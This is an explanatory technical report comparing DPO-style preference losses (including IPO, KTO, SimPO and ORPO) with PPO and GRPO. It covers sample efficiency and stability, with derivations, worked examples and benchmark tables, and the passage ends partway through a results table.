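# DPO-style preference losses compared with PPO and GRPO: evidence on sample efficiency and stability

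## What is being compared, and what do "sample-efficient" and "stable" mean?

Preference alignment is a stage of language-model training in which developers adjust the model towards responses that people prefer. It follows pre-training, where the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text. A pre-trained model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably follow instructions. Developers have two main ways of using preferences to correct this. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and its relatives train the model directly on pairs of responses, one better and one worse. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are reinforcement-learning methods, in which the model writes responses, the responses are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

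The scoring route is older. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them the game's score. Contractors compared pairs of very short clips, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agents learned to earn high predicted reward. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same recipe, with PPO as the optimiser, to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) described it as "complex and often unstable" in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their alternative,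 DPO, needs no separate reward model and no generation during training. They called it "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight", based on experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert recalls that it took practitioners until about the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work, and that many open models then adopted it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced GRPO a year after DPO. GRPO drops PPO's value model, a second network that predicts the score a response will earn, and instead uses the average score of several responses to the same question.

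The original claim was that DPO is simpler and more stable than PPO. Testing that claim, or extending it to GRPO, requires being clear about what the methods share and what "sample-efficient" and "stable" mean.

### From preferences to a reward

Both routes normally begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate good responses to prompts. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who wants help answering a professor's email about a late assignment. The good response suggests an apology, a reason and a new date. A preference pair adds a worse response to the same prompt (here, advice to say you were busy and that professors have to deal with it) and a label marking the better response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected".

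A label of this kind says who won, but not by how much. The usual way to recover a scale is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden numerical reward r, and that

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a game. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

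A reward model is a network that estimates r. Ouyang and colleagues took their fine-tuned language model, removed its last layer, and trained it to output one number for a prompt and a response. The training loss for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The resulting scores are rough, but their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied the training data 72.4% of the time, about as often as those labellers agreed with each other (72.6%).

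PPO and GRPO can use a reward model to score responses. DPO does not need one because it applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model's own probabilities.

### The objective that both routes share

In this literature the language model under training is the "policy", meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Since the reward model is only an estimate, a policy that chased its score without limit could drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore tie the policy to a reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model it started from. They measure the distance between the two with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

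KL(policy, reference) = the sum over all responses y of policy(y) × log(policy(y) / reference(y)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses. A policy that gives one of them 90% has a divergence of about 0.37, and a policy that always gives the same response has a divergence of about 0.69.

The shared objective is then to maximise

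expected reward − beta × KL(policy, reference),

where beta sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

The best possible policy under this objective comes from multiplying the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/beta) and rescaling the results to sum to one. An extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by e^(1/beta), which is about 2.7 when beta is 1, 7.4 when beta is 0.5, and 22,000 when beta is 0.1. Nobody can compute this policy directly, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible response. PPO and GRPO approach it by sampling responses and scoring them, and DPO by a change of variables that makes the rescaling cancel.

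### Whose responses, and whose labels?

Training can also differ in where the responses come from. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines s as the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. In offline training, s is infinite because every response exists before training starts. In online training, s is 1, and the current policy generates new responses for every update. Values in between are semi-online, and the paper's experiments used 5, 10 and 100.

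This choice is separate from the choice of loss. Developers usually run DPO offline and GRPO online, but Lanchantin and colleagues also ran DPO online. A study that compares offline DPO with online GRPO changes both the loss and whether training is online, so readers cannot tell which change affected the result.

"Online" here means that responses are generated during training, though the labels may have been collected earlier. InstructGPT's policy generated new responses throughout PPO, but the reward model that scored them had been trained on comparisons people made beforehand, mostly of text from earlier supervised models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) also updates the reward model as new choices come in. Christiano and colleagues had already found in 2017 that collecting feedback during training improved results and kept the agent from exploiting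 weaknesses in the learned reward.

Preference labels can come from people or from a model. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whereas Lambert observes that most modern DPO runs use preferences labelled by a strong model. Researchers who compare methods often do the same. In their instruction-following experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues scored several responses with a reward model and paired the best with the worst. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs. Labels from a model are cheap and give the experimenter a fixed standard to measure against. But the experiment then tests agreement with that model, including its biases. Lanchantin and colleagues saw their policies write longer and longer responses because their reward model gave longer responses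 higher scores. Online DPO also needs new labels at every update, which in practice have to come from a model, so it loses one of DPO's advantages, that it doesn't need a reward model.

### Four things to count as a sample

A method is sample-efficient if it gets a given result from few samples. The trouble is that papers count different things.

Preference labels are the natural unit of sample size when people do the judging. Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used an online method with fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Both methods trained a reward model, so the tenfold saving is evidence about when and how to collect labels, not about DPO. Extra labels also bring diminishing returns. In the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, the gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is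 the KL divergence the developer allows. If K is not the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million makes the gain only about 1.4 times as large. Labels can also be hard to count, because InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and one ranking of nine yields 36 pairs that are far from independent.

Prompts are a separate resource from labels, because reinforcement learning can use unlabelled prompts. Two methods can therefore use the same labels but different data. InstructGPT's training used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model, and 31,000 unlabelled prompts for PPO. Rafailov and colleagues note that in their summarisation experiment PPO used additional unlabelled prompts and DPO did not.

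Rollouts are the responses that the policy generates during training. Offline DPO uses none, although its dataset contains responses that were produced earlier. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 for each of about 144,000 mathematics questions, so a single pass over the questions would take about 9.2 million. A system can use few labels but many rollouts. The agents of Christiano and colleagues, for example, needed human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. Lanchantin and colleagues describe a similar tension within DPO, which wastes samples by discarding every generated response except the chosen and the rejected one, but saves memory because each training step handles only two.

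Compute per gain in quality is the broadest measure. It covers generating responses, scoring them, updating the policy, and holding any extra models in memory, such as PPO's value model, which is typically about as large as the policy. It can't be inferred directly from the number of rollouts, since hardware can generate many responses in parallel when the generating model changes only occasionally. Comparisons also need a fixed quality target, because a run that uses less compute but stops at a lower quality isn't necessarily more efficient.

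### Four ways to be stable

"Stable" also has several meanings. The simplest is that training does not suddenly collapse. DPO has no guaranteed advantage here. Lanchantin and colleagues report that DPO training often diverged abruptly, and they had to adjust the optimiser to reduce these instabilities.

"Stable" can also mean that results change little when training is repeated with a different random seed, which fixes chance elements such as the order of the data. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for ordinary DPO over three seeds. For GRPO on reasoning tasks with checkable answers (a verifiable reward, not a preference), *QLPO* (2026) reports 0.5 and 0.7 points on two models, also over three seeds. These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks and models differ, and three runs give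 only a rough idea of spread. Stability also depends on what is measured. In the *QLPO* runs, accuracy hardly changed between seeds, but average response length varied by about 12% of its mean.

"Stable" can also mean that a method tolerates changes to its hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) tried four values of beta from 0 to 1 with offline DPO and online GRPO, and checked automatically whether the outputs had the required format. GRPO kept a perfect format score even when beta was zero, while DPO broke down when beta was low. This test is narrow, and it changes both the loss and the source of the responses. The same value of beta is also not an equivalent setting in the two methods, because in GRPO beta only weights the KL penalty, whereas in the DPO loss it multiplies the whole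 comparison between the two responses.

Finally, by "stable" some researchers mean resistant to overoptimisation, in which the score being optimised keeps rising while true quality falls. To study it, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, found that DPO-style methods also overoptimise, even without an explicit reward model, and that the same kind of curve fits them. A run can overoptimise even when its loss curve is smooth and every seed gives nearly the same result.

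### An invented example

Suppose a team wants its model to win 60% of comparisons against the version it started from, and tries two methods. The figures here are made up.

| | Method A: offline, from pairs | Method B: online, from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Prompts | 40,000 | 30,000 (20,000 unlabelled) |
| Rollouts during training | 0 | 600,000 |
| GPU-hours | 20 | 300 |
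| Win rate with three seeds | 59.8%, 60.0%, 60.2% | 57%, 60%, 63% |
| Win rate after halving beta | 48% | 59% |

Method B needs a quarter as many labels as Method A, but Method A needs a fifteenth as much compute, so advocates of either could call it sample-efficient. Method A is more stable across seeds, while Method B is more stable when beta is poorly chosen.

Which count matters depends on prices. If a human label costs $1 and a GPU-hour costs $3, Method A costs $40,060 and Method B costs $10,900. If a model supplies the labels at a tenth of a cent each, Method A costs $100 and Method B costs $910.

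## How do DPO and its relatives learn from pairs?

DPO treats the language model as its own reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective that both routes share and solve for the best policy under a given reward. They then work backwards from a policy to the reward it would be best for, and fit that reward to the preference pairs.

### From the shared objective to a loss

The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so the reward and the KL penalty fit inside one average. For a single prompt, the aim is to maximise the average, over responses y from the policy, of

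r(y) − beta × log(policy(y) / reference(y)).

Dividing by −beta turns this into something to minimise. Since r/beta is the logarithm of e^(r/beta), the reward can then move inside the log:

log(policy(y) / (reference(y) × e^(r(y)/beta))).

The average of this expression would be a KL divergence if the values in the denominator summed to one. They don't, so call their sum Z and divide by it. The quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between the policy and the rescaled distribution, minus log Z. The policy has no influence on Z, and a KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore

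best(y) = reference(y) × e^(r(y)/beta) / Z.

Since nobody can compute Z, DPO solves the same equation for the reward:

r(y) = beta × log(best(y) / reference(y)) + beta × log Z.

The expression for the reward still contains Z, but Z is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each 50%, their rewards are 1 and 0, and beta is 0.5. The best policy then gives them 88.1% and 11.9%. Dividing each probability by 50%, taking the log, and multiplying by beta gives 0.28 and −0.72. Both figures are 0.72 below the true rewards because they leave out the same term, beta × log Z, so the difference between them is still exactly 1.

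DPO puts the policy under training in the place of the best policy, and adjusts it to make the observed labels as likely as possible. Write s(y) for the log-ratio log(policy(y) / reference(y)). Then

DPO loss = −log sigmoid(beta × (s(chosen) − s(rejected))).

This is the loss for training a reward model, with beta × s(y), the "implicit reward", in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the implicit reward can express any preferences a reward model can, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. Any reward function then has an equivalent of this form that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt.

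Each training step needs the log-probabilities of two stored responses under two models. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its values once and store them, which Lambert estimates cuts peak memory by about half. Public preference datasets often contain responses that another model wrote. When that model was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned on the chosen responses to get a reference model closer to the data.

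### A worked pair

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so values around −40 are normal for a short answer. This example uses a beta of 0.1, the default in the original paper.

| | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | s(chosen) | s(rejected) | beta × difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (policy = reference) | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
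| First move | −38 | −45 | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Second move | −43 | −48 | −3 | −6 | 0.3 | 0.554 |

The first move is the result a developer would want: the chosen response becomes about 7 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one about 20 times less likely. In the second move, the policy ends up with log-probabilities of −43 for the chosen response and −48 for the rejected one. The chosen response is now 20 times less likely than at the start, but the rejected one is 400 times less likely. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, it still falls well below its starting value of 0.693. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. Chosen responses also become less likely in real training runs.

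### Why badly ranked pairs weigh more

The gradient of the loss, which determines how each update changes the model, is

−beta × w × (gradient of log policy(chosen) − gradient of log policy(rejected)), where w = sigmoid(beta × (s(rejected) − s(chosen))).

An update moves against the gradient, so it pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The weight w is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected response is the better one. It is 0.5 for every pair at the start, and 0.38 after the first move above. If the policy had instead moved to log-probabilities of −45 for the chosen response and −40 for the rejected one, w would be 0.67 and the loss 1.10. Pairs that the policy already ranks well therefore contribute less to training.

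Here, "ranks well" refers to the change from the reference model. The policy in the example gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one from the start, but this did not count because the reference model did too. A small beta also makes w fall slowly. With beta at 0.1, w falls to 0.05 only when the difference in log-ratios reaches about 29.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the weight, raising the log-probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones. On summarisation, the model produced strings of one repeated word. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without the weight the optimiser can keep pushing a rejected response down indefinitely. The weight's drawback is that a mislabelled pair looks just like a pair the model ranks badly, so it keeps a high weight. Conservative DPO, a variant, softens the target by assuming that some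 fraction of the labels are flipped.

### What IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO change

IPO (identity preference optimisation) replaces the sigmoid with a squared loss. Most pairs have a single label, so in the data the chosen response wins every time. Under the Bradley-Terry model a certain win requires an infinite difference in reward, and the DPO loss does keep falling as the difference grows, whatever the value of beta. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, DPO may therefore drift towards always giving the same response. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, instead maximised the probability of being preferred, minus a KL penalty, without converting preferences into rewards. The resulting loss has a finite target:

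IPO loss = (s(chosen) − s(rejected) − 1/(2 × beta))².

With beta at 0.1, the target is 5. In the worked example, the loss starts at 25, reaches zero after the first move, and is 4 after the second. If the difference grew to 8, the loss would rise to 9, and training would then reduce the difference. The target is relative to the reference model, which can be a weakness. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the rejected response's log-probability under the reference model exceeds the chosen response's by more than the target, a policy with zero IPO loss still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

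KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) does without pairs. Each response needs only a label of good or bad, such as a thumbs-up from a user. The method borrows from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In *KTO* (2024) the reference point z is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, and

loss for a good response = a × (1 − sigmoid(beta × (s(y) − z))),
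loss for a bad response = b × (1 − sigmoid(beta × (z − s(y)))).

Computing z exactly would require new responses from the policy, so KTO estimates it by matching the prompts in a batch with responses to other prompts, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing a negative average with zero. The weights a and b correct for unbalanced data. With one good response for every ten bad ones, the paper recommends setting b to 1 and a between 10 and 15.

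Preference data could be much cheaper to collect if it didn't have to come in pairs. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preferences labelled by a model, using DPO, KTO, and KTO with only one response from each pair. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with verifiable answers, DPO scored 40.0%, KTO 53.5%, and KTO with one response per pair 50.0%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, all three scored within a point of each other.

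SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. It also requires the chosen response to win by a margin, gamma:

SimPO loss = −log sigmoid(beta × log policy(chosen) / length(chosen) − beta × log policy(rejected) / length(rejected) − gamma).

Dividing by length can reverse a ranking. Suppose that after the first move in the worked example, the chosen response has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 30. Their average log-probabilities per token are −1.9 and −1.5, so the rejected response has the higher score. With beta at 2 and gamma at 1, the loss is 1.95 and the pair gets a large weight, even though it was already ranked correctly under DPO.

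ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) also drops the reference model, and it merges supervised fine-tuning with preference training. Let p(y) be e raised to the average log-probability per token, and let odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y)). Then

ORPO loss = −log p(chosen) − lambda × log sigmoid(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected)).

The first term is ordinary imitation of the chosen response, and the second is the comparison, weighted by lambda. For the same two responses, p is 0.15 and 0.22, which gives odds of 0.18 and 0.29. ORPO was designed to start from a pre-trained model so that developers could skip the separate fine-tuning stage.

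### How much the variants differ once they are tuned alike

Papers that introduce variants of DPO usually report that the variants beat it. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough check in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They compared eight losses offline, using the same pairs and the same fine-tuned starting model. For most combinations of loss and model, they tried at least six values of beta and three or four learning rates, and the whole project took about 651 GPU-days. They gave ORPO a separate fine-tuning stage and a beta, neither of which it originally had.

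Four of the losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the two scores. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) are pointwise, with terms that push each score up or down separately. The table gives the best result for each loss. The Llama columns show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges responses against those of a fixed baseline. The Qwen column shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, a verifiable task.

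| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 5.0 | 10.3 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 10.4 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 10.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 10.6 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

On the 8B model, the four pairwise losses scored within 1.4 points of each other, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 on each score, while preference training itself added more than 16 points. The average gap between pairwise and pointwise losses was larger, at 5.1 points. No other way of splitting the eight losses into two groups of four, out of 70 in total, gives a gap as large (p = 0.014, the lowest value the test can produce). On the 3B model the gap was only 0.5 points. It also disappeared on an easier task, summarising Reddit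 posts, where seven of the eight losses won over 90% of comparisons and a pointwise loss, APO-Zero, came first.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest an explanation for the gap. Adding the same amount to both scores changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. Pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's capacity to fit the general level of the scores for each prompt, which doesn't improve the ranking. If so, the gap should be widest when the model has some spare capacity but not enough to learn both the level and the ranking. They found this pattern in very small artificial networks, and the gap vanished when the data had no differences in level between prompts. The evidence from language models is weaker, since the predicted signature appeared in the 8B model but results were mixed in the 3B models.

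They did not test KTO. Its loss also has separate terms for good and bad responses, so if this explanation is right, KTO should do worse than DPO on moderately difficult tasks. But in the experiments in *KTO*, it matched or outperformed DPO at every model size. Neither study resolves this conflict.

Tuning made more difference than the choice among pairwise losses. The original one-stage ORPO, trained on UltraFeedback alone, reached 14.8% on the 8B model. With a separate fine-tuning stage it reached 24.1%, against 23.4% for DPO. The best beta for DPO ranged from 0.003 to 0.1 depending on the model and task, so the default of 0.1 was often far from the best setting. ORPO was also sensitive to tuning. Its best run on the 8B model scored highest of all, but its three best settings averaged 25.7%, the lowest such average among the four pairwise losses.

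The fine-tuning stage needed little data. With every loss, models that were first fine-tuned on about 10% of the 208,000 available demonstrations scored at least 95% as high as models fine-tuned on all of them.

Other recent writers disagree about how much the variants matter. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of more than 50 papers, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) treat SimPO's advantage over DPO as established and ask what explains it. In the results above, SimPO was 0.8 points ahead of DPO on the 8B model, but 0.9 behind on the 3B model and 1.3 behind in mathematics at 14B. The near-tie among pairwise losses fits better with Lambert's view that the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. Carefully tuned DPO can therefore reasonably represent the pairwise losses as a group in the comparison with PPO and GRPO, at least for offline training, the only kind that Gorbatovski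 and colleagues tested.

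## How do PPO and GRPO learn from scores, and is GRPO contrastive too?

While DPO compares two responses with each other, PPO and GRPO compare each response's score with a baseline. They make the response more likely if it scores above the baseline, and less likely if it scores below. PPO's baseline is the value model's prediction, and GRPO's is the average score of the responses sampled for the same prompt.

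### One PPO update

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO is used with a language model, the policy starts each round by writing a response to every prompt in a batch. The reward model then scores each finished response, and developers usually subtract a KL penalty at each token.

A raw score is a poor guide to what to reinforce. If every response to an easy prompt scores around 5, reinforcing in proportion to the score pushes all of them up, and the small differences between them disappear in noise. PPO therefore subtracts a prediction. The value model reads the response as it grows and estimates, before each token, what the finished response will score. In the simplest version,

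advantage of a token = final score − prediction just before that token.

Suppose the response scores 2, and the value model predicted 0.5 at the start and 1.6 just before the last sentence. Subtracting the prediction from the score gives the first token an advantage of 1.5 and the first token of the last sentence an advantage of 0.4. PPO normally uses generalised advantage estimation, which blends this difference with the change in the prediction from one token to the next. If PPO used only the change in the prediction, a token that raised it from 0.5 to 1.6 would get an advantage of 1.1, and a token that left it unchanged would get zero. A good value model can therefore give more credit to the parts of a response that mattered, but it is hard to train because the reward model usually gives a score only at the end of the response.

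Generating text is slow, so PPO can take several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step, the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the responses. PPO tracks the change with a ratio for each token:

ratio = the token's probability under the current policy / its probability when the policy generated it.

The quantity to maximise, for each token, is

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − epsilon, 1 + epsilon) × advantage).

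Here clip replaces any ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. With epsilon at 0.2, a common choice, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. If a token had a probability of 10% and has an advantage of 1.5, the objective rises from 1.5 to 1.8 as the probability grows to 12%, then stays flat, so raising the probability further gains nothing. If the advantage is −1.5, the objective stops improving once the probability has dropped to 8%. The min matters when an update has moved the probability the wrong way. If the token with the negative advantage has risen to 13%, the clipped value is −1.8, but the min is the unclipped −1.95, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

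The value model also trains on each batch to reduce the squared error of its predictions. PPO then discards the batch and generates a new one.

Clipping made a large difference in the original experiments. Schulman and colleagues trained small networks on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three seeds each, and scored them on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at an epsilon of 0.2, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping reached 0.74. Clipping has no effect if developers take only one gradient step per batch, because every ratio is then exactly 1.

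### Four models in memory

PPO on preferences needs at least four models. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists them as the policy (or "actor"), the reference model, the reward model and the value model (or "critic"). The reference and reward models are frozen, so they need memory only for their weights. The policy and value model are trained, so they also need memory for gradients and for the optimiser's running averages.

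*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) assumes 18 bytes per parameter for a model in training and 2 for a frozen one. PPO's four models, at 7 billion parameters each, then need about 280 GB. The survey puts both DPO and GRPO at about 140 GB, which covers a policy and a reference model. That count is right for GRPO when a simple rule supplies the reward, as in mathematics. With preferences, GRPO also needs a reward model, and a frozen one of the same size adds 14 GB. In preference alignment, GRPO thus uses about 45% less memory than PPO, and nearly all of the saving comes from dropping the value model. These figures exclude the memory for generating text, which is higher for GRPO because it generates several responses to each prompt.

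### GRPO replaces the value model with a group

For each prompt, GRPO generates a group of G responses and scores them all. The advantage of each response is

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose a reward model gives four responses the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12.

| Response | Score | Score − mean | Advantage |
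|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 1.34 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| D | −1 | −1.5 | −1.34 |

The rest of GRPO's update is much like PPO's, with the same ratio and clipping, except that the KL penalty goes directly into the loss instead of into the scores. Every token of response A gets an advantage of 1.34, whether it made the response good or was only filler. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) describes this uniform credit as the method's main weakness for multi-step reasoning.

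Adding 10 to all four scores would not change the advantages, which suits a Bradley-Terry reward model because its scores are only defined up to an additive constant. Multiplying the scores by a positive constant would not change the advantages either, so GRPO can update the policy just as strongly on differences that are mostly noise in the reward model. For example, scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01 give the same advantages as those in the table.

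REINFORCE, the older method behind both PPO and GRPO, multiplies each response's score by the gradient of its log-probability. Its variant RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses the mean score of the other responses as the baseline. For response A, that baseline is 0 and the advantage is 2. This is 4/3 of GRPO's "score − mean", and the factor is the same for every response in the group, so switching between the two baselines has the same effect as changing the learning rate. The real difference between GRPO and RLOO is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, as Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

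### The contrast inside GRPO

GRPO's gradient contrasts good responses with bad ones, even though the method learns from scores. This is easiest to see when the reward is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. At the first step on a new batch, ignoring the KL penalty, GRPO moves the parameters by the average of advantage × push(y) over the group. Here push(y) is the gradient of log policy(y), the direction to change the parameters to make response y more likely.

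Suppose 2 of 8 responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each incorrect one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The two correct responses contribute 2 × 1.73 / 8 = 0.433 times their average push. The six incorrect ones contribute −6 × 0.58 / 8 = −0.433 times theirs. The two weights are equal and opposite, and they match the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick prove that this always happens. With k correct responses out of G,

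GRPO update = spread × (average push(correct) − average push(incorrect)), where spread = √(k × (G − k)) / G.

The spread is 0.5 when half the responses are correct, 0.33 when 1 of 8 is, and zero when all the responses get the same mark.

Preference alignment normally uses graded scores, and a similar formula covers them. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) shows that GRPO then contrasts two weighted averages, in which responses far from the mean count for more. For the four responses in the table above, the update is

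0.45 × [(0.75 × push(A) + 0.25 × push(B)) − (0.25 × push(C) + 0.75 × push(D))].

The same update is also a sum over all six pairs in the group, with each pair weighted by the gap between its scores, so the pair A and D counts three times as much as A and B. Developers use GRPO this way. For example, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with groups of eight and a Bradley-Terry reward model in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*.

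### GRPO's gradient beside DPO's

For one preference pair, the DPO update is

beta × w × (push(chosen) − push(rejected)),

where w is the weight that is larger for badly ranked pairs. Both methods therefore move the model towards better responses and away from worse ones, with equal total weight on the two sides. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Two*, a paper first posted in October 2025, conclude that GRPO is in effect DPO carried out online. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, draw a practical conclusion from the resemblance: they generate a few attempts at a task, and train on the best and the worst with a DPO-style loss.

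Important differences remain.

| | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the responses | Usually another model, or an earlier one, before training | The current policy, during training |
| Weight on a comparison | Large if the policy ranks the pair badly, small if it ranks it well | Depends on the scores, not on how the policy ranks the responses |
| Limit on each step | None in the loss | Clipping, once the ratio leaves the range around 1 |
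| Reference model | Part of every comparison | Separate KL penalty |

The first two rows are connected. A DPO pair stays in the dataset however well the policy has learned it, so the loss needs a weight, w, that shrinks as the policy learns the pair. GRPO has no such weight, but its groups are sampled from the policy as it trains. When the policy stops writing a certain kind of bad response, that kind no longer appears in the groups, and the loss stops pushing against it. If a developer ran GRPO's loss for a long time on a fixed set of responses, only clipping and the KL penalty would limit how far it pushed the policy.

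Wu and colleagues use "contrastive" broadly, for any loss whose gradient makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely, whatever the weights. PPO also qualifies when rewards are 0 or 1 and the value model's predictions lie in between, because correct responses then have positive advantages and incorrect ones negative. GRPO is closer to DPO than PPO is, since its weights on good and bad responses always balance exactly and both kinds of response come from the same prompt. But two contrastive methods can still produce different models, because the result of training depends on the weights and the source of the responses.

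### Groups of two

If GRPO works by contrast, a group needs only one good and one bad response. The usual view was that GRPO needs large groups, because the mean of two scores is a very poor estimate of the policy's average score. Wu and colleagues argue that a small group makes the comparison noisier but does not change what is being compared, and that developers can average out the noise by putting more prompts in each batch. They also argue that two responses by one model to one prompt share some noise, which cancels when one response's gradient is subtracted from the other's. They derive this effect mathematically but do not measure how large it is in practice.

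They tested the idea by comparing groups of two with groups of sixteen on three models: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Each run trained on 7,500 questions from either MATH, a set of competition problems, or DAPO-Math, a similar set. It went through the questions ten times, so runs with groups of two used 150,000 rollouts and runs with groups of sixteen used 1.2 million. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, with the result for groups of two first.

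| Model, training set | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Minerva Math | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 69.3 / 70.2 | 49.5 / 51.3 | 16.3 / 16.8 | 9.5 / 10.1 | 22.3 / 23.1 | 2.1 / 8.5 |
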